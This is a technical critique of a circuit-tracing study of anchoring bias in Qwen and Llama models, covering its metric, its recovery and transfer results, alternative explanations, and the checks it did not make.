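This affects how to read their faithfulness test. They run the model on the control prompt, let the circuit compute normally, and replace everything else with activations from the anchored prompt. A score of 0 means the model is as anchored as it is on the anchored prompt, and 1 means the anchor's effect on the metric has disappeared. A high score therefore shows that keeping the anchor's influence out of the circuit's edges is enough to prevent the effect, but not that the effect could appear if those edges alone carried that influence.

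For example, if the anchor affects the answer only when two routes are both active, as in an AND gate, a circuit containing just one of them would get a perfect score. The reverse test would run the anchored prompt, keep the circuit intact and replace all other activations with those from the control prompt.

### The metric

The metric compares the letter for the right answer with the letter for the anchor in the prompt:

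- m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option
- Δm = m on the anchored prompt − m on the control prompt

This example uses the question with the answer 27, a low anchor of 15 and invented logits. On the control prompt, the letters for 27 and 15 have logits of 14.0 and 12.5, so m is 1.5. After the sentence containing 15, the logits are 13.6 and 13.7, so m is −0.1 and Δm is −1.6. The ratio of the anchor's probability to the right answer's has grown by a factor of exp(1.6), or about 5. Δm would also be −1.6 if m fell from 5.0 to 3.4. In that case 27 would still be much more probable than 15, so the metric can detect anchoring that doesn't change the answer.

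The metric has two weaknesses: it ignores the other seven options, and it assumes that the model favours the correct answer to some degree. Owusu and colleagues don't report how often the models answered correctly on the control prompts. If a model can't identify the correct answer, that answer is just one of the options that are not the anchor. De Varda and colleagues avoided this problem in their arithmetic study by using the model's own answers in the metric.

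### Does the metric follow the behaviour?

Before tracing, Owusu and colleagues compared m with the model's expected value, which is the sum of each option's value times its probability. They divided the change in expected value by the range of the options. A shift of −0.112 means the estimate fell by 11.2% of the range, or about 4 days for options from 15 to 49 days. They then calculated the rank correlation between the fall in m and the shift towards the anchor.

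| Model | Anchor | Shift in expected value | Questions that moved as expected | Mean Δm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | low | −0.112 | 98 of 100 | −1.28 | 0.47 |
| | high | +0.134 | 95 | −2.29 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-Instruct | low | −0.141 | 75 | −3.69 | 0.29 |
| | high | +0.202 | 82 | −7.10 | 0.60 |
| Llama | low | −0.035 | 98 | −0.12 | 0.33 |
| | high | +0.042 | 87 | −0.31 | 0.75 |
| Llama-Instruct | low | −0.063 | 92 | −0.78 | 0.34 |
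| | high | +0.023 | 65 | −1.41 | 0.18 |

Every average moves in the expected direction, so the metric passes a basic test. The correlations are less convincing. Four of the eight are 0.34 or lower, even though both measures come from the logits of the same nine letters, and that overlap alone should produce some correlation.

The weakest case is Llama-Instruct with high anchors. The correlation is 0.18, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.36 if each question counts once, so the metric may not track the behaviour at all in this case. The anchor moved 16.0% of the probability between options but raised the expected value by only 2.3% of the range. In the base model, it moved 9.7% of the probability and raised the expected value by 4.2% of the range. Much of the movement in Llama-Instruct was evidently not towards the high end.

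An invented item with a high anchor of 49 shows how m can miss this. For simplicity, only three options have any probability:

| Prompt | 15 | 27 (correct) | 49 (anchor) | Δm | Shift in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Anchored, estimate moves up | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −1.25 | +0.16 |
| Anchored, estimate moves down | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −1.25 | −0.09 |

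In both anchored cases, the right answer falls from seven times as likely as the anchor to twice as likely, so Δm is the same. But in the last row, the model has mostly switched to the option furthest from the anchor. Tracing with this metric finds whatever weakens the right answer relative to 49, which could be anchoring on some questions and general distraction on others. The Llama-Instruct circuit for high anchors is therefore weak evidence about anchoring, even if it reproduces m well.

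### How much the circuits recover

Owusu and colleagues ranked components ("nodes") and edges with attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients. They summarised each method by the area under its faithfulness curve, as in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, but clipped every value to between 0 and 1 first. These are the ranges over the four models and two anchor directions:

| Ranking | Recovery score |
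|---|---|
| Nodes, attribution patching | 0.361–0.671 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.602–0.714 |
| Edges, attribution patching | 0.840–0.958 |
| Edges, integrated gradients | 0.915–0.971 |
| Random edges | 0.250–0.328 |

Random edges score at least 0.25, so the lowest node score is not far above chance, while the best edge circuits score far above it.

The Llama-Instruct circuit for high anchors scored 0.953 even though its metric had the weakest link to behaviour, so a high score is not evidence of a good metric.

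Owusu and colleagues conclude that sparse circuits of edges capture anchoring better than isolated components do. The scores don't quite establish this, because Mueller and colleagues found the same gap between edge and node circuits on all the tasks in their benchmark. Mueller and colleagues suggest that node circuits do badly because including a component means including all its outgoing edges, which makes the circuit large. The gap may therefore be due more to how the benchmark counts size than to anchoring.

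### Transfer between anchors and between models

Owusu and colleagues also tested each circuit on the opposite anchor direction and on the other version of the same model. Over all circuit sizes, recovery was 0.931 to 0.981 with a circuit from the opposite anchor, and 0.903 to 0.985 with one from the other version. Circuits with only 5% of the edges show larger differences. These values are unclipped, and random circuits of the same size score about 0:

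| Tested on | Own circuit | Circuit from the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen-Instruct, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama-Instruct, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen-Instruct, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
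| Llama-Instruct, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

Circuits mostly transfer well between low and high anchors, which Owusu and colleagues interpret as evidence of a shared pathway. Transfer between base and instruction-tuned models is less reliable, especially for low anchors, and they conclude that later training changes which edges matter most. Edge overlap alone would not have revealed this difference, because at this size low- and high-anchor circuits share 66% to 71% of their edges, and circuits from base and instruction-tuned models share a similar 64% to 66%.

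Some of the scores raise doubts about the edge rankings. When Llama-Instruct is tested on low anchors, the circuit found with low anchors recovers 0.408, but the one found with high anchors recovers 0.807. A circuit found with other prompts should not do twice as well as one selected for these. One possible cause is that Owusu and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score, so a small circuit can include edges that work against the effect but leave out the edges that balance them. Another is random variation in the ranking. Either could also lower the scores when a circuit is transferred between model versions, so poor transfer there isn't clear evidence that the pathway changed.

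Values far above 1 are a problem too. A recovery of 1.743 in Qwen-Instruct, where the average gap is 3.69, means that m ended up about 2.7 logits above its level on the control prompt. The circuit has overshot, but clipping gives it a perfect score.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains how chance can change a circuit. A method estimates each edge's score on individual inputs, averages the scores over a limited dataset, and keeps the edges that pass a cut-off. An edge just inside the top 5% on one sample can fall outside it on another, so small changes in the scores can change which edges the circuit includes. Wu and colleagues note that the integrated-gradients method used here has this weakness. Repeating the analysis on new samples of questions would show which edges keep consistent scores.

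Redrawing would also give the overlap figures a baseline. If two low-anchor circuits from different questions share only about 70% of their edges, an overlap of 66% to 71% between low- and high-anchor circuits would be nearly as high as it could be. If the low-anchor circuits share 95%, the low- and high-anchor circuits clearly differ.

### Where the edges are

For each layer, Owusu and colleagues summed the absolute scores of its outgoing edges. The scores were concentrated in the middle to late layers in both Qwen models, but in the earlier layers in both Llama models. Within each model, low and high anchors gave almost the same profile across layers, with a correlation above 0.99.

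Huang and colleagues had also found effects mainly before the middle layers when they patched activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used only ten questions, and for six of them the model first had to say whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor. The agreement is encouraging for Llama, but the Qwen results show that anchoring isn't always an early-layer effect. Adding up scores also favours early layers, because an early component has edges to more later components. Comparing the model families is therefore safer than interpreting either profile on its own.

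### Other explanations for the circuit

The model could instead be copying the anchor, which appears in both the slot-machine sentence and the list of options. A model biased towards repeated text would raise the probability of the letter for 15 without making any estimate. The check against expected value can't rule this out, because moving probability to the lowest option also lowers the expected value.

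*Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) shows how closely models can follow a number in the prompt. The prompts asked six models to find the errors in a text and stated how many there were, either two too many or two too few. In four GPT and Claude models, raising the stated number by four raised the reported count by 3.28 to 3.74. When the stated number was too high, 93% to 100% of these models' answers repeated it exactly. On one text, GPT-4o found one real error and invented five more, matching the stated six. The two Gemini models hardly responded to the number. Yang points out that the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from imitation or from following instructions. The prompt also presented the number as a fact about the text, so copying is probably less common when the number comes from a slot machine.

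Owusu and colleagues could use the option probabilities they already have for a first indication of whether the model is pulled towards 15 or copies it. A pull should also make nearby values such as 19 more likely, while copying should raise only the probability of 15.

The control prompt could also explain some of the strong transfer between the two circuits. It replaces the number with Xs, so each pair differs in whether there is a number as well as in its value. The right answer is part of m for both anchors, so an edge that weakens the right answer whenever an unexpected number appears would lower m in both cases and belong to both circuits. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing a low anchor directly with a high one, such as 10 with 65, so that both prompts contain a number.

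Finally, the circuit may carry any number that could affect the answer, including useful ones. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares irrelevant and informative anchors on the same scale:

anchoring index = (ln high-anchor estimate − ln low-anchor estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differ by the same ratio as the anchors. Suppose anchors of 15 and 49 from a slot machine lead to estimates of 24 and 30. The index is then 0.19. If the same anchors lead to estimates of 20 and 40 when the prompt presents them as figures for a similar case, the index is 0.59. A model should use informative numbers, so blocking a circuit that carries both random and informative numbers would also remove useful information.

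### Checks made and checks missing

Owusu and colleagues made these checks:

- They matched the token length of the prompts and varied the order and number of options.
- They compared the metric with behaviour before tracing.
- They tested the selected edges together and compared them with random edges.
- They tested fixed circuits on the opposite anchor and on the other version of the model.

They also acknowledge that their results come from one dataset, one format, one metric and two model families. They report none of the checks in this table:

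| Open question | Experiment | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the answers? | measure accuracy on the control prompts and trace only the questions it gets right | a similar circuit means that guesses did not shape the result |
| Does the circuit work on new questions? | rank edges on half of the questions and test on the rest, keeping all versions of a question together | similar recovery supports a claim beyond these 100 questions |
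| Is the circuit stable? | redraw the questions, rank the edges again and compare the circuits | edges that keep dropping out do not belong in the claim |
| Does the weak metric matter? | trace Llama-Instruct again with expected value as the metric | a different circuit means that the first one did not explain the shift in estimates |
| Is it copying? | use an anchor that is not an option, such as 14 when the lowest option is 15 | if the estimate still falls, copying the number cannot be the whole cause |
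| Does the circuit respond to any number? | pair the low-anchor prompt with the high-anchor prompt, and compare the letters for the two anchors | a circuit that still has high recovery carries the number's value |
| Is it specific to irrelevant numbers? | test the same edges with an informative number in the prompt | a much weaker effect would support a separate pathway |
| Can the edges produce anchoring? | run the anchored prompt with control activations outside the circuit | m should fall to its anchored level |
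| Does the circuit just choose between letters? | test the same edges on multiple-choice questions without numbers | high recovery there means that the circuit is not specific to anchoring |
| Does the result hold for free answers? | let the model write its estimate while the circuit's edges carry control activations | the estimate should return to its level without the anchor |
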